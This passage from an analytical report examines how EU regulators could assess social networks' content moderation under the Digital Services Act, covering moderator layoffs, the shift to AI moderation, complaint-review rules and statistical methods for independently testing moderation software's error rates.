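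### What a social network's assessment would have to answer

The DSA does not list these questions, but a network that could answer them with its own data would have avoided the faults the Commission found at AliExpress, as well as the gaps that arise in moderating speech.

- How many posts, notices and complaints does each language's queue receive in a week, and how many hours do qualified reviewers have for them?
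- How long does a reviewer get for each type of decision? The network should have tested whether decisions improve when reviewers have more time.
- How many violations does the software miss? Posts that it has already flagged cannot show this, so the estimate needs a sample of the rest.
- Which other measures would reveal a failure if the main one looked good? A network that reports only how many of its removals software made could reach 99% while most violations stayed online.
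- How often does removed material come back, and do the same accounts post it?
- How many people saw an illegal post before the network removed it, and how many of them saw it because the network recommended it or ran it as an advertisement?
- How many lawful posts did reviewers and software remove by mistake, in each language?
- Who carries out the checks that dishonest users have most reason to evade, such as advertiser verification, and how many cases does each person handle?
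- What increase in waiting times or errors would make the network hire, and did it do so the last time that happened?

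## When software replaces moderators

AliExpress had too few reviewers partly because it overestimated its detection software. Large social networks are now replacing reviewers with software, so when officials ask about a small team, the company will often answer that it no longer needs a large one. The DSA gives platforms room to rely on software when they first decide on a post, but much less when a user complains about the decision.

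### How far the networks have moved

TikTok has announced cuts to its European safety teams every year since 2024. After dismissing its 300 Dutch moderators, it told the Irish government in March 2025 that about 300 jobs in Dublin were at risk, reportedly in the unit that handles moderation, according to *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2025), a factsheet from Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions. In July 2025, moderators in TikTok's 150-person trust and safety department in Berlin protested against a plan to replace them with AI. In August, the company announced hundreds more job cuts in London.

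On 1 July 2026 TikTok presented a new plan to cut 667 jobs in Dublin. This is 40% of its Irish workforce, according to Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that TikTok will also create about 320 jobs, for a net loss of around 300.

These announced cuts account for well under half of the fall in TikTok's published staff count. The number of moderators it reported for the EU fell by about 2,700 between early 2024 and late 2025, while the cuts in the Netherlands, Dublin and Berlin came to 750 jobs, not all of them held by moderators. Expired contracts with outside firms and the new rule on language proficiency may account for some of the rest. Irish unions also accuse TikTok of dismissing people in smaller, "quiet" batches. The latest Dublin cuts took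 effect at the end of August 2026, so they should first appear in the transparency report due by the end of February 2027.

Software already finds most of what TikTok removes. Elton (2026) reported in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. A person may still judge a video that software has found, so software did not necessarily make 97% of the decisions. Up to 5.6 million of that quarter's removals did not start with software.

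In January 2025 Meta limited proactive enforcement mainly to illegal content and the most severe violations, leaving most lesser ones until a user reports them. The same year it ended its contract with a moderation company in Barcelona, Telus, which then laid off 2,062 people. They had reviewed posts in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Catalan is not one of the EU's 24 official languages, so the published staff counts are unlikely to show how Meta's Catalan staffing changed.

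In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. The change seems to have come faster. By June, large language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

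X has less than half as many moderators as it did in 2023, but it is harder to tell whether software has replaced them. Kaushal and colleagues found that in November 2023 X reported no automated detection or decisions to the Transparency Database, while TikTok reported that most of its decisions were fully automated. X's transparency report contradicted its database filings, so the filings are a poor guide to how much moderation the company has moved to software.

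### The companies' reasons and the workers' objections

Meta justifies the change mainly by quality. In early tests, its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had noticed. They also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and Meta can add capacity in any of them as needed. This is a serious argument in the case of small languages, because keeping one Estonian reader on duty at all hours takes 5.6 people, and software that read Estonian well would provide the same cover at little cost.

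The other likely reason for replacing moderators is to save money. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that Meta was automating moderation mainly to help pay for its AI investments, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denies this. TikTok cited efficiency, "alignment with global priorities", AI and automation as reasons for its 2026 cuts, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026).

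Some of the work may be going to cheaper moderators instead of software. In an interview in MKFM's *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*, Chadfield, a representative of the British union CWU, called the London cuts a "sham redundancy" and said that TikTok was moving the jobs to a contractor whose staff would be new to the platform. In Barcelona, lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the layoffs followed from the end of the contract, and the press account of their defence doesn't mention AI. A regulator should therefore ask a company whether it has moved the work to a contractor, which raises questions about language, training and local law, or to software, which raises questions about accuracy.

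The Irish Communications Workers' Union objects to which jobs TikTok is cutting as well as how many. Its members' open letter, which Israel quotes, lists people who write the rules, experts in particular markets and languages, and specialists in child abuse and violent extremism. The Irish Examiner's *Loss of up to 300 Irish jobs at TikTok* reports that the company also planned to restructure its AI data team in Dublin and move quality assurance to other regional hubs. An AI system depends on people in these jobs to write its rules, provide its training examples and check its work. Moving the jobs would not necessarily weaken the system, but losing the staff's knowledge of European languages would.

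TikTok responded to similar criticism from British members of parliament that it would continue to combine AI with human moderators. It also said it had found over 99% of the violating content it removed before anyone reported it, Nation.Cymru reported. That percentage covers only what TikTok removed, so it leaves out violating content that neither software nor users caught. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that the moderators' job was to catch this remaining content. She and the unions have an obvious interest in keeping the jobs, and the companies have an obvious interest in saving money.

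*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints that staff still working at Meta made to the Guardian. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages and the systems could still do poorly in some languages.

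### What the Commission and the law say about automation

The Commission has not objected to automation as such. In its January 2025 answer on the Dutch dismissals, Virkkunen added that it was closely monitoring TikTok's compliance and would take formal enforcement steps "if appropriate". None of the cases the Commission has announced against TikTok since then concerns the size of the moderation team.

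The DSA treats first decisions and complaints differently:

| Stage | Can software decide alone? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The platform restricts a post on its own initiative | Yes | The terms and conditions describe the tools (Article 14(1)), and the statement of reasons discloses automation (Article 17(3)(c)) |
| The platform decides on a notice | Yes | The decision meets the usual standard for notices, and the reply discloses automation (Article 16(6)) |
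| The platform decides on a complaint | No | Appropriately qualified staff supervise the decision (Article 20(6)) |

Article 14(1) requires a platform's terms to explain its moderation tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. When a platform restricts a post, Article 17(3)(c) requires it to tell the author whether it used automated means to find the post and whether it used them to make the decision. The author can then see that software was involved, but not which system was used or how certain its result was.

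The Transparency Database records each decision as fully, partially or not automated. A decision can be recorded as partially automated whether a moderator studied the post for ten minutes with a translation tool or only clicked to confirm the software's choice. To find out which happened, officials have to ask the platform for its logs.

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely on the basis of ...". Van Sparrentak relied on this wording when she asked whether TikTok could still comply without its Dutch team. The article covers complaints about removed or hidden posts, suspended accounts, lost earnings and rejected notices. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives appeals against disabled accounts as its example of appeals that people still decide. In the EU, qualified staff must also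 supervise appeals over a single removed post.

The Act is less clear about how closely staff must supervise complaint decisions. The more natural reading is that a person must look at each complaint, because otherwise it would be decided solely by automated means. Recital 58 supports this reading by describing complaint systems as "subject to human review where automated means are used". A platform could argue that staff may instead oversee the system as a whole and check a sample of its decisions. The requirement to review each complaint is an inference from the text, and the Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on it.

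In 2023 the Court held, in a data protection case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A reviewer who confirms almost everything the software proposes resembles that lender. European data protection authorities also advise that a human reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Neither the ruling nor the advice is about the DSA, but a regulator could apply the same reasoning to it.

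### When human review becomes a formality

Human review can lose its value without anyone intending it. Reviewers may see the software's verdict before they read the post, and then look for reasons to agree. If the software is right nine times out of ten, agreeing is usually correct. It is also nearly always quicker, since overturning a decision may require an explanation or a supervisor's approval. Managers add to the pressure if they score reviewers on speed or how often they match the system. As a result, reviewers may confirm errors they would have noticed had they not seen the verdict.

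The time available for each case is the easiest sign to check. Suppose a network receives 100,000 appeals a month and has 20 reviewers, who each spend 130 hours a month on them. Together they have 2,600 hours, or about 94 seconds per appeal. In that time a reviewer has to read the post and its context, consider the user's explanation, check the rule and decide. Once Meta's commitments take effect, its reviewers may have attached files to read as well. More time per appeal requires many more people:

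| Time per appeal | Reviewers needed for 100,000 appeals a month |
|---|---|
| 94 seconds | 20 |
| 3 minutes | 39 |
| 5 minutes | 64 |
| 15 minutes | 192 |

An average of 94 seconds does not prove that the review is a formality. If 80,000 of the appeals are plain spam cases that take 30 seconds each, reviewers have nearly six minutes for each of the other 20,000. The network's logs should show whether reviewers divide their time this way. If software closed the 80,000 without anyone looking at them, reviewers would have almost eight minutes for each remaining appeal. Those reviews would look careful, but on the stricter reading the network would be breaching Article 20(6) 80,000 times a month.

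Reviewers' near-total agreement with the software is harder to interpret, because an excellent system would also produce it. An official needs an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong in appealed cases. If it is wrong in 10% of them and reviewers overturn only 1%, they are missing at least nine errors in ten. The network could get such an estimate by giving a sample of appeals to experienced reviewers who cannot see the software's decision. The falling success rate of complaints in HateAid's project could mean that review had become a formality or that first decisions had improved.

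Language is the third thing to check. Twenty reviewers cannot cover 24 official languages unless some of them read more than one. Reviewers who cannot read a post's language depend on machine translation, and if the translation loses the slang that misled the moderation software, they will unknowingly confirm the mistake. Reviewers can also have enough time in one language and too little in another. If 1% of the 100,000 appeals are in Estonian, a single full-time reader has almost eight minutes for each. If 20% are in German and two people handle them, they have 47 seconds for each.

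### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can guard against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and can override the result. But the act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, does not include content moderation, so the requirement does not apply to a system that only judges posts.

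The AI Act also largely defers to the DSA for very large platforms. Under recital 118, AI models built into these platforms fall under the DSA's systemic risk rules, and regulators should presume that the AI Act's corresponding duties are met unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

Two other parts of the AI Act could matter a little. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It would cover a chatbot like Meta's support assistant, which can help users report posts, but not the model that then judges those posts. Annex III includes software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a tool that scores moderators on speed and agreement could count as high-risk once the rules for such systems apply. This is an inference, and the classification would protect moderators as employees more than it would protect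 users. Officials have to rely on the DSA for human oversight of moderation itself.

### How a staffing duty could apply to an AI-run system

The narrowest approach is to require enough reviewers to handle the appeals that the system generates. This approach has the firmest basis in the DSA's text, because Article 20 requires qualified staff and diligent, timely handling of complaints. Only a small inference is needed to conclude that the number of staff must match the number of complaints. Van Sparrentak's question points toward this approach, as does Dimitratou's question about who will check the evidence people attach to their appeals to Meta.

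Under this approach, automating first decisions can increase the number of people a platform needs. If software restricts 5 million posts a month and users appeal 2% of those decisions, reviewers receive 100,000 appeals. If it restricts twice as many posts and the appeal rate stays the same, the platform needs twice as many reviewers. Even a low error rate produces many potential appeals on a large network. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything posted, which could still mean nearly 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. However, a platform could reduce its staffing duty by making appeals difficult, and the approach does not address threats that nobody has reported.

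A broader approach is to check whether a platform has people who can oversee the software and correct it. The Irish union argues for this, saying that only quality jobs can provide moderation oversight and a rapid response on policy. Meta accepts much of the idea, saying that its experts will write the rules, train the systems and measure their performance. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the measures against systemic risk, alongside resources for moderation. Recital 87's mention of local expertise supports the inference that this work requires people who know each language.

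An official applying this approach would ask who would notice that the software was misreading a new Estonian slur, who could change its behaviour, and how long that would take. A few people per language may be enough, because this work, unlike answering notices, doesn't need cover at every hour. TikTok's Dublin cuts would be a greater concern under this approach than in a simple headcount, because they affect quality assurance and the people who write the rules. But a company can call almost anyone an overseer, so the official would need examples of errors those people had found and corrected.

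Tonneau and colleagues go further and want people to make the decisions, with software only ranking posts for review. They argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more lawful speech. This is a policy recommendation, since the DSA does not require a person to make the first decision. Their evidence also comes from models that newer ones outperform. That evidence does not necessarily contradict Meta's tests, because software can make fewer mistakes than hurried reviewers and still make many.

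The opposite approach is to require a level of results and leave staffing to the platform. Breton came close to this in 2023, when he wanted Twitter to have enough resources to make up for whatever its technology could not do. Meta applies a version of it to itself, saying it will switch to AI only where AI consistently outperforms its existing methods. The legal argument for this approach is that Article 35 requires effective measures and mentions moderation staff only as an option. The conclusion that good results would be enough is an inference, and the AliExpress decision counts against it, because the Commission faulted the company for not comparing its moderators with their workload.

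Good results from software cannot replace staff in handling complaints, because Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise those decisions however accurate the software is. About 20% of the hateful tweets in Tonneau's sample were gone after five months, so software that removed 25% would be an improvement but still leave three quarters online. Regulators would therefore have to set the required removal rate themselves for each language, and have someone other than the platform measure it.

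The three approaches are compatible because they apply to different parts of the work. For Estonian, a regulator could judge first decisions by their results, ask for someone who can recognise and correct the software's mistakes, and check that appeals get enough time. At five minutes each, 1,000 Estonian appeals a month would take about 83 hours. Two full-time people who read the language well could handle them and still have more than half their time to check the software.

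## Testing an automated moderation system

A regulator can accept software in place of moderators only if someone has measured how often the software is wrong. The DSA requires platforms to publish error figures, but the platforms calculate these themselves and seem to have used very different methods in the first standardised reports.

### What platforms must publish about their software

Article 15(1)(e) requires providers, except small ones, to explain what they use automated moderation for and what safeguards they apply, and to give indicators of its accuracy and "possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c), as Prighter reproduces it, also requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by each official EU language.

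Under the European Commission's reporting template, platforms must report precision, recall and accuracy separately for each system they use. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system flags. Accuracy is the share of all decisions, to flag an item or leave it alone, that are correct. Platforms may also report these figures separately for text, images, audio and video. A video in German with English subtitles counts under whichever language the violation is in. A violation that is only in the picture does not count under any language.

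The instructions call for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall can't be calculated from removed content alone, because it also depends on the violations that the software left up. The instructions don't specify how to find those violations, so each platform chooses a method and describes it in a text field of at most 5,000 characters.

Platforms must also publish a measure of how much violating content people saw, such as its share of all views. Where applicable, they must estimate how many views such content received before they acted on it. These figures reflect harm better than a count of posts, since one missed video with a million views matters more than a hundred that nobody watched.

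The breakdown by language covers only the EU's 24 official languages. Russian is the first language of roughly a quarter of Estonia's residents, but a network can report on Estonian without testing its software on posts in Russian.

### Why high accuracy proves little

Suppose people publish a million posts, of which 2,900 are hateful, the rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. The software has a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%, the figures Facebook reported for the second half of 2025.

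| | Software flags | Software leaves up |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 hateful posts | 1,508 | 1,392 |
| 997,100 other posts | 63 | 997,037 |

The software makes 1,455 mistakes in a million decisions, so it is 99.85% accurate, but it misses almost half of the hate speech. Software that flagged nothing would make 2,900 mistakes and still be 99.71% accurate. Both figures are high mostly because violations are so rare.

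Precision and recall are more informative, but a platform can raise one by accepting a lower value for the other. A high score threshold limits removals to the clearest cases, which improves precision and lowers recall. Officials should therefore ask for both figures at several thresholds, because a single pair describes the system at only one threshold.

### What eight networks reported

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that eight social networks reported for July to December 2025. The table gives them as percentages and adds one column. If a network used the standard definitions and tested a single set of items, its three figures determine what share of that set were violations.

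| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the tested set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 96 | 52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100 | 97 | 73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 98 | 87 | 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92 | 96 | 93 | Roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84 | 94 | 95 | No share fits |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 | About 96% |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 | About 75% |
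| YouTube, users' content | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7 | 96.3 | 99.96 | About 60% |

X's figures, for example, imply that about three quarters of the items in its test were violations. For every 1,000 violations, its software missed 13.5 and wrongly flagged about two harmless items, a total of 15.5 mistakes. Its accuracy rate works out to 11.6 mistakes per 1,000 items of any kind. At that rate, 15.5 mistakes correspond to about 1,340 items, of which 1,000 were violations.

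Three quarters of the posts on X do not break its rules, so X cannot have tested its software on ordinary posts. It probably used posts that the software had already flagged or that moderators had already reviewed, and TikTok seems to have done something similar. A recall of 99% on such a set is a weak result, because the set leaves out threats that nobody noticed. Facebook's 52% is much lower, but Facebook may have used a harder and more representative test, on something like the real mix of posts.

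YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its software caught only one or two of every 1,000 violations in users' content. Software that flagged nothing would have had the same accuracy on those items, 98.92%. YouTube relies heavily on automated detection, so an unusual counting method is a more likely explanation than software that catches almost nothing. YouTube should be able to clarify this. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of items, perhaps because it averaged the results of several systems.

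Most of the networks also failed to provide the breakdown by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. X listed moderators for only nine, so at least eight languages had neither a moderator nor a test result on X. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, and Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. But a figure for Belgium, for example, combines Dutch, French and German, so it could hide poor results in any of them. Pinterest gave no breakdown, which Trujillo and colleagues attributed to its mainly visual content.

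The paper gives conflicting accounts of how LinkedIn reported. According to its main analysis, LinkedIn reported on 22 languages, although its interface supports only 15 EU languages. According to a later passage, LinkedIn reported by country. The first account is more likely, because it includes a count of languages and because the paper elsewhere counts only three networks that reported by country. LinkedIn's own file would show which account is correct.

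Networks may have closed some of these gaps in their August 2026 reports, so anyone building a case should start from those.

### Two sets of records that disagree

Platforms report the same moderation decisions both as totals in their transparency reports and individually in the Transparency Database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with all 630 million statements of reasons that the eight networks filed in the database for the same six months.

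X labelled nearly all of its statements as non-automated, yet it made practically all of the decisions they covered on the day the user posted the content. The researchers call this implausible. X also labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic (artificially generated) media and only a few dozen as concerning text, although the network consists largely of text. It reported 20.9 million actions on its own initiative under its house rules but filed no statements for them.

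Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation but marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions on users' content but filed statements for only 170,000, while TikTok reported 259 million and filed 169 million statements.

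These gaps don't prove concealment, since separate teams may fill in the two systems or interpret "automated" differently. The comparison also can't show which record is right or reveal decisions that a platform left out of both. On a scale of one to five, the researchers gave X's database filings 1.00 and its transparency report 4.67, which tied with Meta's services for the best report score. The report score reflects completeness and formatting and doesn't measure whether X's software works.

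Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency means little unless outsiders can verify what a platform discloses. The error figures are a good example, because checking them requires a new test.

### How to run an independent test

The tester first has to write down which rule the system should enforce. "Hate speech" may mean a crime under German law or a breach of Meta's terms, and the two only partly overlap. Platforms' own figures mostly concern breaches of their terms. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A platform that narrows its rules can improve its recall without removing anything more, because posts that it now permits no longer count as missed. To compare one year with the next, a tester therefore has to keep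 the definition fixed. This is a concern with Meta, which cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies, according to a finding by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar cited by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati.

Platforms' existing records are often too vague to replace a definition. The same Danish study found that 91% of Snapchat's own-initiative decisions and 70% of Facebook's fell into an unclear "other" category.

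The tester then draws a sample for each language from everything people uploaded, including posts that software blocked at once. This has to be done by the platform or an official with access to its databases, because outsiders who collect public posts cannot see the blocked ones and so cannot measure how much the software caught. The sample should also contain recent posts that the developers did not use for training, since people who spread hate change their vocabulary and last year's test may overstate how well the software works this year.

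Several people who read the language should then label each post without seeing the software's decision. One reviewer is not enough because violations are so rare that even a low rate of labelling errors can distort the results. In a sample of about 103,000 posts, for example, the software might catch 156 of 300 real violations, a recall of 52%. If a single reviewer wrongly marks one harmless post in 500 as hateful, the tester will record 206 violations that don't exist. The software will correctly have not flagged nearly all of those posts, so its recall will appear to be only 31%.

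If three reviewers made independent mistakes, a majority vote would leave only about one such false violation. Their mistakes are not fully independent, because the same ambiguous joke can mislead all three. The tester should therefore publish how often the reviewers disagreed and send disputed posts to someone with more expertise, such as a lawyer if the rule is a criminal statute.

Finally, the tester calculates precision and recall for each language, with a margin of error. If the software catches 40% of 300 violations in Estonian and 60% of 300 in German, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the software is clearly worse at catching violations in Estonian. A 5-point gap in a test of that size could be due to chance.

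### The cost of a random sample

Measuring precision takes little labour. Three reviewers each check the same 300 posts that the software flagged, spending 36 seconds per post, the speed Tonneau and colleagues assumed. This takes nine hours of work in total and estimates a precision of 96% to within about 2 percentage points.

Measuring recall takes a lot of labeling because the missed violations are scattered among many harmless posts. At 2,900 violations per million posts, a tester has to label about 103,000 random posts to find 300 violations. That takes roughly 3,100 hours, or two people working full time for a year, for one language and one rule. The result is still only accurate to about 6 percentage points either way, so if measured recall is 52%, true recall could be anywhere from 46% to 58%. Halving the margin would take four times as many posts.

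The difference in effort may explain why companies advertise precision more readily than recall, but they can still afford the test. At the German wage of $15.15 an hour, 3,100 hours cost $47,000, and the same test in all 24 languages would cost about $1.1 million. A real programme would cost more because it would also have to cover rules on threats, fraud, child abuse and other content.

### Weighted sampling

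A tester can measure recall with fewer labeled posts by sampling more heavily where violations are likely. A second model, different from the one under test, scores the posts that the software left up. The tester labels a large share of the suspicious posts and a small share of the rest. To correct for this uneven sampling, the tester counts each violation found as the number of posts it represents.

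The table applies this to the million posts from the earlier example, on the assumption that the 30,000 most suspicious of the remaining posts contain 1,000 of the 1,392 missed violations.

| Group | Posts | Labelled | Violations found | Each stands for | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 1,571 | 400 | 384 | 3.9 | 1,508 |
| Left up, suspicious | 30,000 | 5,000 | 167 | 6 | 1,002 |
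| Left up, the rest | 968,429 | 20,000 | 8 | 48.4 | 387 |

The estimated recall is 52% (1,508 out of 2,897). Reviewers labelled 25,400 posts instead of 103,000, which cut the work from 3,100 hours to about 760. The margin of error is about the same, at 5 to 6 percentage points.

The last row is the weakest part of the estimate, because more than a quarter of the estimated misses are based on only eight posts. Finding four posts instead of eight would raise the estimated recall to about 56%, and finding sixteen would lower it to 46%. Reviewers read 20,000 posts to find those eight, but this group holds the violations that neither model recognises, such as new slang, and leaving it out would make the software look much better than it is. A platform that reports recall from a pool of already suspicious posts is effectively leaving this group out.

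Testers can also use weighted sampling to measure exposure. If they pick posts with a probability that depends on their views, they can measure what share of the hate people saw came from posts the software missed. Posts with few views need a separate sample, because they can still contain serious threats.

### What appeals and notices add

Complaints already provide outside evidence about moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

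Neither percentage is an error rate. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and those who go to an outside body are a smaller, more determined group. Suppose software restricts 5 million posts in a month, users appeal 2% of the decisions and the platform reverses 30% of those. The known mistakes come to 30,000, or 0.6% of all restrictions. The true error rate is higher because some people with a good case never appeal, but it could be 1% or 15%. Both percentages also combine decisions by software with decisions by people.

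Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 90% of the company's removals worldwide were correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In its DSA reports for the second half of 2025, Meta put the precision of its automated systems at 96% and 97% respectively. The two sets of figures cover different regions and kinds of decision, so both may be right. The gap suggests either that Meta's software is more precise than its moderation as a whole or that the company used a more lenient test for the DSA, and a regulator could ask Meta which is the case.

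Appeals by authors reveal only wrongful removals. The best existing evidence on harmful content that stays up is how networks respond to notices, and their responses differ widely. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that Facebook took 9 moderation actions for every 100 items that people reported as illegal, compared with 53 at YouTube and 64 at X. For items reported by trusted flaggers, Facebook took 3 actions per 100 and TikTok took 62.

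Facebook's 3 in 100 may understate its response to trusted flaggers. They seem to have listed about 17 items in each notice, many of them about scams, and suspending one account may have dealt with many items at once. The figure still looks worrying because trusted flaggers are recognised experts. An independent reviewer could check Facebook's decisions at fairly low cost by reassessing a few hundred items on which it took no action. This would show whether Facebook was wrong to leave expert reports without a response, though it would not measure recall across the network.

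### Tests of commercial tools

Some of the more thorough public tests of moderation software examine products that companies sell to other websites. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five such services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. They had access only to the answers, not to the models.

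The services often treated a word for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. As a result, they flagged harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, posts that argued against hate, and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. They also missed hate expressed through hints or stereotypes rather than slurs, especially hate against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

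Large social networks mostly run their own systems, and at least some of the versions tested date from 2023, so the findings don't give an error rate for Facebook or TikTok today. They are more useful for designing a test. A random sample of 300 violations may include only a handful of veiled insults against one group, too few to show that the software misses most of them. Testers should therefore add difficult examples in each language, written or chosen by people who know the local politics, and report those results separately from the estimate for ordinary posts.

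### Language models as moderators

Large language models can follow a written rule and take context into account, which should help them recognise veiled hate and posts that quote a slur to criticise it. Few public tests compare their performance across the EU's languages. The study by Tonneau and colleagues is the most relevant, but only five of its eight languages (English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese) are official in the EU. No published test seems to cover all 24 official languages with a realistic mix of posts, so the only evidence that a model moderates Estonian as well as German is what the companies themselves report.

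The main finding about GPT-5.1, that it caught most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones, follows largely from how rare violations are. A model that catches 80% of the hate and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts would find 2,320 of the 2,900 violations in the million posts, but it would also flag 9,971 harmless posts, more than four for every real violation. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless post in 3,900. A model can therefore seem excellent on a test set that is half hate and still be unfit to delete posts by itself.

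In Meta's internal tests, by contrast, its automated systems made 13% fewer mistakes than its reviewers and found 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often the systems make mistakes or what share of violations they find. If reviewers found 50 of every 100 violations, for example, the systems would have found 55. Meta also gave no separate results by language, and critics on its staff say the errors are concentrated outside English.

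### What stronger models change

Models have improved since the published tests, which weakens the case for having people make every first decision. One practical design has a second, stronger model check the posts that the first one flags. In the example above, the first model flags about 12,300 posts. If the second confirmed 95% of the real violations among them and only 2% of the harmless posts, the platform would remove about 2,200 hateful posts and 200 others, a precision of 92%. These rates are assumptions, and the harmless posts that the first model wrongly flagged are the ones the second is most likely to get wrong. One person could check all 12,300 posts in about 120 hours, so a platform could test the second model with little labor.

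A platform with results like these would have a good argument for letting software decide first on spam, nudity and ordinary hate speech in widely spoken languages. The argument would be much weaker for Danish or Estonian until someone tests the system in those languages, and complaints in every language would still need qualified staff.

Stronger models also reduce the staff time needed for testing. The better the second model ranks the posts that the software left up, the fewer posts people have to read to find the missed violations. A language model could label most of a sample, while people check some of its labels to estimate how often it is wrong. It should not be the model under test or a closely related one, because both may overlook the same slang, and the test would then not count those violations as missed.

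People still have to decide what counts as a violation. A weighted test of a single rule takes about 760 hours per language. Running it twice a year, to match the transparency reports, takes roughly one full-time person per language, or about 24 across the EU. Three people must label each post, so every language needs at least three readers, who can also have other duties. Meta reported exactly three for Estonian, while X, LinkedIn, Snapchat and Pinterest reported none. The European Commission's template requires a platform's total number of moderators in full-time equivalents but has no separate entry for people who test the software, so officials would have to ask for that figure.
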